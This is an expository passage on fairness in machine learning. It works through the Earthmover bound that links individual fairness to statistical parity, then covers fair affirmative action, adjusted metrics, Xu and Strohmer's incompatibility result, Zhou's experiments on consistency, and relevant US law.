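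Rules with two outcomes are enough to find the worst-case gap between groups. Given a rule with 66 market segments, you can merge all the segments that are more common in $S$ than in the other group into one outcome and the rest into another. The merged rule still satisfies the Lipschitz condition, since further processing of the outcomes preserves it. The gap between the groups' probabilities of the first outcome equals the total variation distance between their outcome distributions under the original rule.

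The bias turns out to depend on how far apart the groups are under the similarity metric. The Earthmover distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, measures this. Picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible applicants, with the same total amount in each pile. The distance is the least average distance you have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other:

$$d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)=\min_{h}\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

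Here $h(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$. It can't be negative, the amounts leaving $x$ must add up to the share of $S$ at $x$, and the amounts arriving at $y$ must add up to the share of $T$ at $y$.

For example, suppose every applicant has a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. A lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score. This rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because two applicants' chances of approval differ by exactly the distance between them.

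| Score | Share of S | Share of T | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Approved overall | 25% | 65% | |

You can turn $S$ into $T$ by moving 40% of $S$'s members from a score of 0 to 1 and leaving the rest in place. The average distance moved is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

No plan does better than 0.4. When people differ in only one number, the Earthmover distance is the area between the groups' cumulative distributions. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) also uses this standard formula. From a score of 0 up to 0.5, the cumulative shares are 60% and 20%, and from 0.5 up to 1 they are 90% and 50%. The difference is 0.4 throughout, so the area is 0.4.

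The lender's rule creates a gap of 40 percentage points, exactly the Earthmover distance.

### The theorem and its proof

Dwork and colleagues prove that under total variation distance, the bias never exceeds the Earthmover distance, and that the two are equal if $d$ is a true metric and no distance is greater than 1. In the example, therefore, no Lipschitz rule can create a gap of more than 40 points.

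The paper sketches a short proof of the upper bound in a remark. The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing a pair of people so that the first, $X$, is a random member of $S$ and the second, $Y$, is a random member of $T$. The two draws may depend on each other. Every plan for moving earth is a coupling, where $h(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing the pair $(x,y)$.

1. Take any Lipschitz rule and any coupling. The rule's average chance of outcome 0 in $S$ is the average of $\mu_X(0)$, and its average chance in $T$ is the average of $\mu_Y(0)$.
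2. The gap between the groups is therefore the average of $\mu_X(0)-\mu_Y(0)$ over the pairs.
3. For each pair, the Lipschitz condition says that this difference is at most $d(X,Y)$.
4. So the gap is at most the average distance within pairs.
5. This holds for every coupling, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is the Earthmover distance. It also holds for every Lipschitz rule, including the one with the largest gap.

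In the example, you can pair 60% of $S$ with members of $T$ who have the same score. The remaining 40% of $S$ score 0, and their partners score 1. Only the pairs with different scores can contribute to the gap, and each contributes at most 1.

Proving the lower bound requires showing that some Lipschitz rule reaches the Earthmover distance. The proof uses linear programming duality. Every minimization program with a finite best value has a partner maximization program, built from the same numbers, with the same best value, and vice versa.

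In the economic interpretation of the dual of the earth-moving problem, a contractor sets a price at each location and offers to buy the earth wherever $S$ has it and sell it back wherever $T$ needs it. The selling price at $y$ can't exceed the buying price at $x$ by more than $d(x,y)$, or you would move the earth yourself. By duality, the contractor's maximum profit equals your lowest cost of moving the earth. If each location is a person and the price there is that person's chance of approval, the limit on price differences is the Lipschitz condition, and the contractor's profit is the gap between the groups' approval rates.

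Unlike probabilities, though, prices don't have to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting all prices by the same amount doesn't change the profit, so we can shift them so that the lowest is 0. If no distance exceeds 1, the highest price is then at most 1, and the prices are valid probabilities.

The equality requires both the triangle inequality and distances of at most 1. Suppose A is 0.1 from B and B is 0.1 from C, but A is 1 from C, which breaks the triangle inequality. A's and C's chances must be within 0.2 of each other because each must be within 0.1 of B's, yet the Earthmover distance is 1 if earth moves directly from A to C. If distances can exceed 1, two people could be 5 apart, and the Earthmover distance between them would be 5, but their probabilities can't differ by more than 1. This second problem is easy to fix by replacing every distance above 1 with 1, which has the same effect under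 total variation. The theorem then holds for any metric.

### Comparing chances by their ratio

Dwork and colleagues prove only the upper bound for the log-ratio version of the condition. The bound follows immediately because that version is stricter. They asked whether there is an exact description of when the log-ratio version implies parity, and the question still appears to be open.

The upper bound can be improved, however. The log-ratio condition applies to both approval and refusal, and together these limits imply that two people at distance $d$ can differ in their chance of approval by at most

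$$\frac{e^{d}-1}{e^{d}+1}$$

This is at most $d/2$. Substituting that bound into step 3 of the coupling proof shows that a rule satisfying the log-ratio version can't create a gap larger than half the Earthmover distance.

In the example, half the Earthmover distance is 0.2. Solving the linear program gives a true maximum of about 0.157. One rule that reaches it approves 30.3% of applicants with a score of 0, 50% of those with 0.5 and 69.7% of those with 1, so it approves 40.2% of $S$ and 55.9% of $T$. The lender's original rule isn't allowed, because it gives some people no chance of approval and others a large one.

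The example also suggests why an exact formula is hard to find. The largest log-ratio gap depends on who else is in the population, as well as on the distances between the members of the two groups. Two people at a distance of 1 can differ by up to 46 percentage points if nobody lies between them, but by only 39 if someone is halfway. Under total variation, the people in between make no difference.

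### What the bound means in practice

The theorem is most useful when two groups differ only slightly. In the earlier example, the groups had repayment chances of 55% and 45%, and a hard cut-off led to a 100-point gap in lending. If the metric is the difference in the chance of repaying, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.1, and no Lipschitz rule can create a gap of more than 10 points.

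The guarantee also applies to any two groups, including ones that nobody thought to protect, which helps with the problem of subsets. In the university example, the students who would excel make up 20% of each group, but the university admits half of these students in one group and a tenth in the other. If the metric treats all these students as alike, the Earthmover distance between the two subsets is zero, and the university must admit both subsets at the same rate.

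The theorem describes the worst Lipschitz rule, so even when groups are far apart, other rules may come closer to parity. Giving everyone the same chance, for example, always satisfies both individual fairness and parity, as Xu and Strohmer (2024) note in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) therefore overstate the conflict in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* when they conclude that the two cannot both hold if the groups have very different features. Xu and Strohmer do prove, however, that a conflict generally arises if one insists on the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity.

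Even a rule that uses the score fully may give distant groups equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in $S$ has a score of 0.5, while half of $T$ has 0 and half has 1. The Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.5, but approving people with a probability equal to their score approves 50% of each group. To create the largest gap, a lender would have to use a stranger rule, such as approving half the applicants at each extreme and nobody in the middle.

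Imposing the Lipschitz condition can also create a gap between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, warns that enforcing individual fairness without considering group outcomes could make disparities worse. Suppose half of each group has a score of 1, the other half of $S$ has 0, and the other half of $T$ has 0.5. Without the condition, a lender that makes a large profit on people with a score of 1 and a small loss on everyone else will approve 50% of each group. With the condition, if it keeps approving everyone at 1, it must give people at 0.5 at least a 50% chance of approval. It then approves 75% of $T$ but still only 50% of $S$.

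### The choice of metric

The bound is a distance, so it changes with the scale of the metric. If you halve all the distances in the three-score example, the largest possible gap falls from 40 points to 20. The lender could then approve 25%, 50% and 75% of applicants at the three scores, which would mean approving 37.5% of $S$ and 57.5% of $T$.

Doubling the distances raises the Earthmover distance to 0.8, but the largest possible gap stays at 40 points, because no rule that depends only on the score can separate these groups any further. A hard cut-off at 1, for instance, approves 10% of $S$ and 50% of $T$. The original metric was therefore already too loose to narrow the worst gap that a score-based rule could create. It still prevented the lender from treating people with the same score differently because of their group or a proxy for it, since such people are at distance zero.

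A regulator could always get a small bound by shrinking the metric, but the lender could then make less use of real differences between applicants. If the regulator shrinks every distance to zero, all applicants must have the same chance of a loan.

The metric also determines whether past disadvantage counts as a reason for different treatment. Suppose 40% of $S$ have a score of 0 but would have had a score of 1 if they had gone to better schools. Without that disadvantage, the two groups would have had the same distribution of scores and an Earthmover distance of zero. But a metric based on actual scores places the groups 0.4 apart, and the Lipschitz condition permits an equally large gap in outcomes. Dwork and colleagues intended the metric to capture the truth about who is similar for the task, or society's best approximation to it. The theorem cannot settle the moral dispute over whether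 the relevant truth is what people can do now or what they could have done.

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes a case in which a minority makes up 10% of the population and a metric related to credit scores splits everyone into two distant clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else. If the clusters are at least 1 apart, the gap between the two groups' outcomes can reach 80 percentage points. A lender might begin by showing the low-credit cluster an ordinary offer on less generous terms, which seems reasonable. If it then replaces that offer with a message designed to repel customers, it drives away most of the minority and keeps most other customers, without violating the Lipschitz condition. Preventing this requires either adjusting the metric or enforcing parity directly.

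Imposing parity also seems to reduce individual fairness more when the Earthmover distance between the groups is larger. Wu, Blume and Yeung describe experiments by Zhou on census data that found this pattern, with a greater loss when the distance came from different averages rather than different spreads.

### Predictions and their errors

The theorem concerns chances of an outcome, but many systems predict a number, such as a student's grades. In this setting, called regression, parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Because this can be too restrictive, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) limits the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions to a chosen tolerance. The coupling argument also applies to this measure. If a prediction changes by at most $\rho$ times the distance between two people, the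 Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions is at most $\rho$ times the Earthmover distance between the groups themselves.

Groups with closely matched predictions can still receive unequal decisions if someone applies a cut-off. Zhao shows that if the Earthmover distance is at most $\epsilon$, the share of people with predictions below any given cut-off differs between the groups by at most $2\sqrt{C\rho\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how densely the predictions can cluster around one value. With $C$ and $\rho$ both equal to 1 and $\epsilon$ equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.2, which allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points in decisions. There is no guarantee if predictions can pile up at a single value.

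Zhao also proves an analogous result for accuracy parity, which requires predictions to be equally accurate in each group. The measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the true value. For two groups with distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the difference between their mean absolute errors is at most

$$\sqrt{\rho^2+1}\;\,W_1(\mu_0,\mu_1)$$

where $W_1$ is the Earthmover distance. If $\rho$ is 1 and the groups are 0.1 apart, their errors can differ by at most 0.14.

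The proof relies on the error being a Lipschitz function. If $h(x)$ is the prediction for someone with features $x$ and true value $y$, the error is $|h(x)-y|$. For another person with features $x'$ and true value $y'$, the prediction differs by at most $\rho\lVert x-x'\rVert$ and the true value by $|y-y'|$, so the error differs by at most the sum of the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt{\rho^2+1}$ times the distance between $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. By the duality between Lipschitz functions and the earth mover's distance, the average errors of two groups then differ by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2+1}$ times the earth mover's distance between their distributions of $(x,y)$.

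Since the proof compares features and true values together, two groups with the same distribution of features can still be far apart. Suppose the features are distributed identically in both groups, but the true value is 0.4 for everyone in one group and 0.7 for everyone in the other. A system that predicts 0.4 for everyone is individually fair and satisfies statistical parity. But it makes no errors in the first group and is wrong by 0.3 for everyone in the second, which is the largest difference the bound allows.

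Zhao tested a related method on the records of law students. The method trains a neural network to represent the students so that the two groups are closer together in Wasserstein distance. At the strongest setting, the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048, averaged over five runs, while the overall error barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.035. The difference in error between the groups fell from 0.011 to 0.006. Because that difference was already small, the experiment is better evidence that the method can reduce statistical disparity than that it can correct a large difference in accuracy.

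## Forcing statistical parity, and what it costs individual fairness

By the Earthmover theorem, the Lipschitz condition guarantees two groups similar outcomes only if the metric places them close together. If the metric places them far apart, a regulator who wants parity has to require it separately. Dwork and colleagues call this preferential treatment, because some members of one group then do better than members of the other who are just like them for the task.

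### Why the two requirements clash

Suppose the two distant clusters from the previous section contain 100 people in total, 10 in a minority $S$ and 90 in the majority $T$. The metric reflects something like a credit score, so one cluster has low scores and the other has high scores. For simplicity, let the distance be 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters.

| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster | Total |
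|---|---|---|---|
| Members of S | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Members of T | 9 | 81 | 90 |

A lender offers loans on either good or ordinary terms. If it offers the good terms only to the high-score cluster, 10% of $S$ and 90% of $T$ get them. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition with total variation distance, because everyone in a cluster gets the same offer and the condition allows any difference in treatment between people at a distance of 1.

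Now suppose the regulator also requires parity. Let $p$ be the chance of good terms in the high-score cluster and $q$ the chance in the low-score cluster. The rate of good terms is $0.1p+0.9q$ in $S$ and $0.9p+0.1q$ in $T$, so the gap between the groups is $0.8(p-q)$. Parity requires this gap to be zero, so $p=q$ and all 100 people have the same chance.

The lender can then no longer use the score. Suppose that, compared with the ordinary loan, it gains 1 from each good offer to a high scorer and loses 5 from each good offer to a low scorer. Offering good terms to everyone would gain 82 and lose 90, so the lender offers them to nobody. If it lost only 2 on each low scorer, it would offer them to everyone. Dwork and colleagues call such solutions trivial because they are fair but ignore what the lender wants. Approximate parity helps only a little. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 4 percentage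 points between the groups, the lender can offer good terms to the two clusters at rates that differ by at most 5 points.

Without parity, though, a hostile lender could send the low-score cluster the repellent message described earlier. The lender would lose nine of the ten members of $S$ but only nine of the 90 members of $T$. Because the message would reach equal numbers from each group, it could look even-handed to an auditor who saw only the list of recipients.

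### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues respond by keeping parity and giving up part of the Lipschitz condition. Similar people must still get similar treatment if they belong to the same group, but there is no longer a strict limit on how differently the rule may treat a member of $S$ and a member of $T$. They call the result fair affirmative action. They add that the relaxation also makes sense when distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them, as they may be if nobody knows how to compare people from different backgrounds.

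The method gives each member of $S$ a random stand-in from $T$, then treats that person as it would treat the stand-in. It has four steps.

1. **Match S to T.** Write $s_x(y)$ for the chance that $y$, a member of $T$, is the stand-in for $x$, a member of $S$. A linear program picks these chances to make the average distance between people and their stand-ins as small as possible. Every member of $T$ must be a stand-in equally often overall, and similar members of $S$ must have similar chances of getting each stand-in.

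2. **Reweight the loss.** Each decision about a member of $T$ now also affects the people that member stands in for. The loss from giving $y$ outcome $a$ therefore becomes

$$L'(y,a)=L(y,a)+\sum_{x\in S}s_x(y)\,L(x,a)$$

3. **Solve the program on T.** The original linear program runs on the members of $T$ alone, with the new loss. It gives each of them a probability $\mu_y(a)$ of each outcome.

4. **Compose the two.** Members of $T$ keep these probabilities. Each member of $S$ gets the average of their possible stand-ins' probabilities:

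$$\mu_x(a)=\sum_{y\in T}s_x(y)\,\mu_y(a)$$

In the example, 90% of the stand-ins must be high scorers, because 90% of $T$ are. The one high scorer in $S$ always gets a high-scoring stand-in, at distance 0. Each of the nine low scorers gets a high-scoring stand-in with probability 8/9 and a low-scoring one with probability 1/9. Only matches between clusters have a nonzero distance, so the average distance is 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.8, which equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. In other cases the average can be larger than the Earthmover distance, because the matching must also treat similar members of $S$ alike.

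The next step is to reweight the loss. $T$ has nine times as many people as $S$, so each member of $T$ also represents, on average, a ninth of a person from $S$. For a high scorer in $T$, that ninth consists almost entirely of low scorers. Giving this high scorer good terms gained the lender 1 before the reweighting and now gains about 0.52. This is still profitable, so the program gives good terms to all 81 high scorers in $T$ and to none of the nine low scorers. After the final step, each low scorer in $S$ has an 89% chance of good terms, and the one high scorer in $S$ is certain to get them.

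| | Lipschitz condition alone | Lipschitz condition and parity | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers in S | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| High scorer in S | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Low scorers in T | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High scorers in T | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All of S | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| All of T | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Lender gains | 82 | 0 | 42 |

The lender gives up about half its gain but can still use the score. It also violates individual fairness, because the nine low scorers in $T$ have no chance of good terms, while the nine in $S$, at distance 0 from them, have an 89% chance.

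### What the method guarantees

Parity holds because the stand-ins represent $T$ evenly, so the average treatment of $S$ is the average treatment of $T$. Dwork and colleagues also allow a small tolerance in the matching, which is then the largest possible gap between the groups' outcomes. Similar members of $T$ get similar treatment because the program in the third step requires it. Similar members of $S$ do too, because they have similar chances of getting each stand-in and later processing can't increase the difference between their chances.

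Between the groups, there is only a bound on the average violation. For any member $x$ of $S$, find the member of $T$ for whom the difference in treatment exceeds the distance between them by the most. Averaged over $S$, this excess is at most the average distance between people and their stand-ins:

$$\mathop{\mathrm{average}}_{x\in S}\;\max_{y\in T}\big[D_{\mathrm{tv}}(M(x),M(y))-d(x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathop{\mathrm{average}}_{x\in S}\;\sum_{z\in T}s_x(z)\,d(x,z)$$

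The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose $x$ gets the stand-in $z$. Since $z$ and $y$ both belong to $T$, their treatment differs by at most $d(z,y)$, which is at most $d(x,z)+d(x,y)$. The excess over $d(x,y)$ is therefore at most $d(x,z)$, the distance from $x$ to the stand-in. Averaging over the possible stand-ins and then over $S$ gives the bound.

In the example, the excess is 8/9 for each of the nine low scorers in $S$ and zero for the high scorer, so the average is 0.8, exactly what the bound allows. On a scale from 0 to 1, that guarantee gives the low scorers in $T$ little protection. If the groups were only 0.05 apart, the same method could guarantee an average excess of at most about 0.05, but the Lipschitz condition alone would already bring the groups within 5 percentage points of parity. The bound is most useful when the distance between the groups falls between these two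 values.

A regulator could enforce parity without stand-ins by dropping the Lipschitz condition between groups, but a hostile lender could exploit this. An honest lender in the example would choose the same rule as before and gain 42. A hostile one could offer good terms to the nine low scorers in $S$ and refuse the one high scorer. That reaches 90% of $S$, the same as in $T$, and treats similar people within each group alike. It costs the lender only 6, and sets up the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent, because nearly all the loans to $S$ go to people who are likely to default. Fair affirmative action rules this out because its matching depends only on the metric, so the lender cannot choose which members of $S$ count as like the strong members of $T$.

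The second step does let the lender influence how $S$ fares, and Dwork and colleagues note that a regulator could remove that influence by skipping the reweighting. Suppose the lender loses 12 on each low scorer instead of 5. With the reweighted loss, the lender offers good terms to nobody, because giving them to the high scorers in $T$ also means giving them to most of $S$, and that is no longer profitable. Without the reweighting, the high scorers in $T$ and most of $S$ get good terms, and the lender ends up 14 worse off than if it had made only ordinary offers. Dwork and colleagues suggest that skipping the step might suit a lender that has done no market research on $S$, or a case where past discrimination gives the decision a special legal status.

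### Adjusting the metric instead

Fair affirmative action keeps the metric but allows violations of the Lipschitz condition between groups. Dwork and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the regulator keeps the condition and looks for a new metric, as close as possible to the original, that makes the Earthmover distance between $S$ and $T$ small. Every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the new metric then comes close to parity.

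The justification is that the original metric may miss potential that people never had the resources to develop. On this view, one of the strongest members of $S$ is in fact similar to one of the strongest members of $T$, even if their current scores differ. A natural change is therefore to adjust the distances between the groups and keep those within each group, perhaps rescaled. Dwork and colleagues give the example of college admissions offices that added points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

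Suppose the scores of $S$ are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and those of $T$ from 0.2 to 1. Adding 0.2 to every score in $S$ makes the two distributions identical, so the Earthmover distance between them falls from 0.2 to zero. A member of $S$ with an original score of 0.5 now counts as similar to a member of $T$ with 0.7, rather than to a member of $T$ with 0.5.

The two-cluster population is harder to fix. If the distances within each group stay as they are, only one adjustment brings the Earthmover distance down to zero. It pairs the nine low scorers in $S$ with the 81 high scorers in $T$, since each set is 90% of its group, and the one high scorer in $S$ with the nine low scorers in $T$. The high scorer in $S$ would then count as similar to the low scorers in $T$, which is the opposite of what the regulator wanted. To avoid this, the regulator could instead shrink the distances within $S$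 to zero and place all ten members next to the high scorers in $T$. The Earthmover distance would then be 0.1, so no Lipschitz rule could create a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

Fair affirmative action and an adjusted metric can lead to the same decisions, but they justify them differently. With fair affirmative action, the regulator admits that some similar people are treated differently for the sake of parity, whereas an adjusted metric classes those people as dissimilar, so nobody's treatment counts as unfair. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the supposed conflict rests on a misconception and that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally opposed. I think the adjusted metric supports that view to a degree. It removes the formal conflict, but only by shifting the disagreement to who is similar to whom, and a rejected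 applicant with the higher score is unlikely to consider that question settled.

### People who belong to several groups

Everything so far involves one protected group and everyone else. Dwork and colleagues expected their method to extend to several groups that don't overlap, but left overlapping groups for future work. A Black woman, for example, belongs to two protected groups. One matching would find her stand-ins among men and another among White people, and the method has no way to reconcile the two.

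A regulator could divide the population into groups that don't overlap, such as Black women and White women. But the number of groups grows quickly as more attributes are included. Wu, Blume and Yeung imagine a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people would have about four people per group on average. With so few, it is hard to estimate a group's outcomes, let alone equalise them across groups.

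### Explicit use of group membership in US law

Fair affirmative action and metric adjustment both use group membership openly, and as of late 2026 US law leaves little room for that. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders, with a few exceptions, to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful.

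### The most accurate route to parity

Fair affirmative action minimises whatever loss the vendor specifies. Xu and Strohmer study a more specific problem, in which a model has already predicted a number for each person, such as a student's future grades. The goal is to adjust the predictions so that they have the same distribution in both groups, while keeping the average squared change as small as possible.

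When the prediction is a single number, the best adjustment works by rank. For example, the students at the 70th percentile of each of two groups both receive the average of their two predictions, weighted by group size. Doing this at every percentile gives the groups identical distributions and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. In more than one dimension, the same idea leads to a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the groups' distributions.

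Suppose two groups of equal size have predicted grades with the same bell-shaped spread, but the average is 3.0 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The best adjustment raises everyone in the first group by 0.2 and lowers everyone in the second by 0.2, so that both groups average 3.2. If one student from each group had a prediction of 3.2, the student from the first group now has 3.4 and the student from the second has 3.0.

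These students started at distance zero and finished 0.4 apart, which no Lipschitz constant can allow. A looser version of the condition might let outcomes differ by a thousand times the distance between two people, but any multiple of zero is zero. Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens whenever the original predictions don't already satisfy parity. They assume that the adjustment must handle any prediction for a member of either group, even one that has not yet occurred, which is reasonable for a system that will keep being used on new people.

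A partial adjustment toward parity doesn't avoid the problem. If it stops a tenth of the way, the two students get predictions of 3.22 and 3.18, which are still different. The theorem therefore covers every optimal compromise between accuracy and parity, except leaving the predictions unchanged.

The 2012 proposal relied on randomness to smooth out differences between similar people, but Xu and Strohmer show that the obvious kinds of random noise do not help here. The condition requires the two students' predictions to have the same distribution. If the noise averages zero, their expected predictions are still 3.4 and 3.0. If both students get noise with the same distribution, their possible outcomes overlap more as the noise grows, but the distributions of their predictions never become identical.

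The theorem applies only to the most accurate adjustments. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that pursue both aims, overstates it by citing it as showing that the two are incompatible except in trivial cases. Suppose two groups differ in their school grades but have the same distribution of test scores. A rule that uses only the test scores can distinguish between applicants, treat similar ones similarly and satisfy parity. This rule is not trivial, though it may be less accurate than one that also uses grades.

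Xu and Strohmer also point out that the best adjustment treats some similar people similarly, if similarity means having the same rank within their own groups. The two students with 3.2 are not similar in this sense, because the one in the first group was above that group's average and the one in the second group was below theirs. This definition is close to the adjusted metric of Dwork and colleagues, which counts the strongest members of the two groups as similar.

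### A looser definition that parity can satisfy

The strict condition fails because it allows no difference in outcome between people at distance zero. Xu and Strohmer therefore use a looser condition, $(\epsilon,\delta)$ individual fairness, which requires that two people less than $\epsilon$ apart receive outcomes less than $\delta$ apart. Two people with identical predictions can now receive different outcomes, as long as the difference is below $\delta$.

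Let $c$ be the largest change that the best adjustment makes to anyone's prediction. Two people who start less than $\epsilon$ apart can each move by at most $c$, so they finish less than $\epsilon+2c$ apart. Full parity is therefore compatible with the looser condition if

$$c\le\frac{\delta-\epsilon}{2}$$

In the grades example, $c$ is 0.2, so $\delta$ must exceed $\epsilon$ by at least 0.4. A college could require that students whose predictions were within 0.1 of each other end up within 0.5 of each other. This limit can't be improved without more information about the groups, because the example reaches it.

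If the permitted difference is smaller, the college can still make part of the adjustment. The fraction guaranteed to be safe is $(\delta-\epsilon)/2c$. Suppose students whose predictions start within 0.1 of each other must finish within 0.3. The fraction is then 0.2/0.4, so the college can make half the adjustment. It raises the first group by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which halves the gap between their averages from 0.4 to 0.2. The two students with 3.2 finish with 3.3 and 3.1. If $\delta$ equals $\epsilon$, the fraction is zero and the guarantee covers only the original predictions.

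The original model may already give similar people different predictions. If its predictions change by at most $K$ times the difference in people's features, and the adjustment moves each prediction by at most $c$, then the adjusted predictions for two people whose features are less than $\epsilon$ apart will differ by less than $K\epsilon+2c$. For the same limit on this difference, a smoother model, with a smaller $K$, allows a larger adjustment.

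Xu and Strohmer applied these results to two datasets. For 20,454 law students, they predicted grades and compared White students with everyone else. For 1,994 American communities, they predicted the crime rate and grouped the communities by whether African Americans made up more than 30% of the population. For predictions from linear regression, their upper estimates of $c$ were 0.959 for the law students and 1.045 for the communities. With a neural network, the estimate for the communities rose to 1.385.

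They then set $\delta-\epsilon$ at 30%, 60% and 90% of $2c$, and found that the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the adjustment was safe. These percentages follow from the formula, so the experiment illustrates the theorem rather than tests it. The tolerances are more informative. With the linear predictions for law students, going 90% of the way to parity requires allowing two students with the same prediction to finish up to 1.73 apart, and going 30% of the way still requires a tolerance of 0.58.

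Those figures probably exaggerate the harm. The estimate of $c$ adds the largest shift in any group's average to the largest stretching of its spread, calculated for the most extreme prediction in the sample. Most students' predictions would move much less. But a guarantee for everyone has to cover the extreme cases, which makes it weak here.

### Measured trade-offs

Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, measured what happens to ordinary people in a dataset rather than the worst case. The main experiment used Adult, a standard set of US census records, to predict from age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

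Zhou first deleted the column for sex or race, then applied a disparate impact remover, an algorithm that moves the two groups' distributions of each feature closer together. Its repair level runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). Zhou trained a new model at each of 21 levels.

To measure individual fairness, Zhou used consistency, which compares each person's predicted outcome $\hat y_i$ with the average for the $k$ people whose original features are most like theirs:

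$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\hat y_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{kNN}(i)}\hat y_j\Big|$$

A value of 1 means that everyone gets the same prediction as all their nearest neighbours. If the model predicts a high income for someone and for four of their five neighbours, that person contributes a difference of 0.2.

The gap between men and women closed at a repair level of about 0.6, and consistency fell gradually as it narrowed. Consistency also fell as the gap between White and non-White people narrowed, though less smoothly. Deleting the sensitive column without repairing the other features gave higher consistency but left a gap between the groups. This partly supports blindness, but only for someone who cares about consistency and accepts the gap.

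The size of the trade-off depended on the method. Zhou compared two established techniques with a new one on the Adult data. Reweighing counts some people more heavily in training, such as women with high incomes. Reject-option classification changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The new method adds a constant to one group's values for a feature, such as women's weekly hours, to bring the groups' averages closer.

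| Adult data, men and women | Gap in predicted high incomes | Consistency | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4.0 points | 0.961 | 0.708 |
| Zhou's method at the same gap | 4.0 points | about 0.975 | about 0.711 |
| Reject-option classification | 4.5 points | 0.962 | 0.713 |
| Zhou's method at the same gap | 4.5 points | about 0.978 | about 0.713 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on people with high incomes and its accuracy on everyone else. At the same gap between men and women, Zhou's method reduced the average disagreement with neighbours by more than a third, from about 0.039 to 0.025 in the first comparison. For race, it did better than both older methods on both measures, with a gap of 2 points and a consistency of about 0.978. Zhou could choose among many settings of the new method but used only one setting of each older method, so the comparison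 favours the new one. Even so, it suggests that some of the individual unfairness in earlier results came from the technique and was not required for parity.

Zhou also used simulated populations of 20,000 people to study when the loss of individual fairness is large. Wu, Blume and Yeung mistakenly present this part of the work as a result from the Adult data, and the previous section repeated the mistake by calling it census data. Zhou varied the Wasserstein distance between the groups' features by changing either the averages or the spread, and then applied the disparate impact remover.

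At an Earthmover distance of 0.2, the repair's effect on consistency depended heavily on how the groups differed. When they differed in the average of one bell-shaped feature, the repair lowered consistency from about 0.98 to 0.94, which tripled the average disagreement with neighbours. When they differed in the spread of that feature, consistency rose slightly, from about 0.953 to 0.963. A second feature, with a skewed distribution, showed the same pattern. Consistency fell from 0.95 to 0.93 in one case and rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the other. So the Earthmover distance alone is not enough to predict how a repair will affect individual fairness.

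The last steps towards parity also seem to harm individual fairness more than the first. Zhou ran reweighing at 11 strengths on 1,000 simulated datasets. Reducing the strength from 100% to 90% widened the gap between groups in 972 datasets and improved consistency in 942. Reducing it from 10% to zero widened the gap in 971 datasets but improved consistency in only 486, about what chance would produce. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, but they suggest that a regulator could often narrow the gap somewhat with little harm to individuals.

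Consistency is a limited test of the Lipschitz condition. It measures similarity by closeness in the recorded features, whereas the 2012 proposal requires a metric for the particular task. It also averages over everyone, so a value of 0.98 is possible even if a few people get very different treatment from all their neighbours. A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets the maximum score of 1.

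The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Of the 16 works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues list, nine used the Adult dataset, nine used German credit records, and eight used records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found only one work that systematically examined fairness, accuracy and computing requirements together. Their survey includes Calmon and colleagues' method, which limits how much it can distort the data.

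## Limiting how far a transformation may change a person's record

The disparate impact remover that Zhou tested changes people's features to narrow the gap between groups, but sets no explicit limit on how much one person's features may change. Calmon and colleagues include such a limit in their method, which randomly rewrites records before a model is trained on them.

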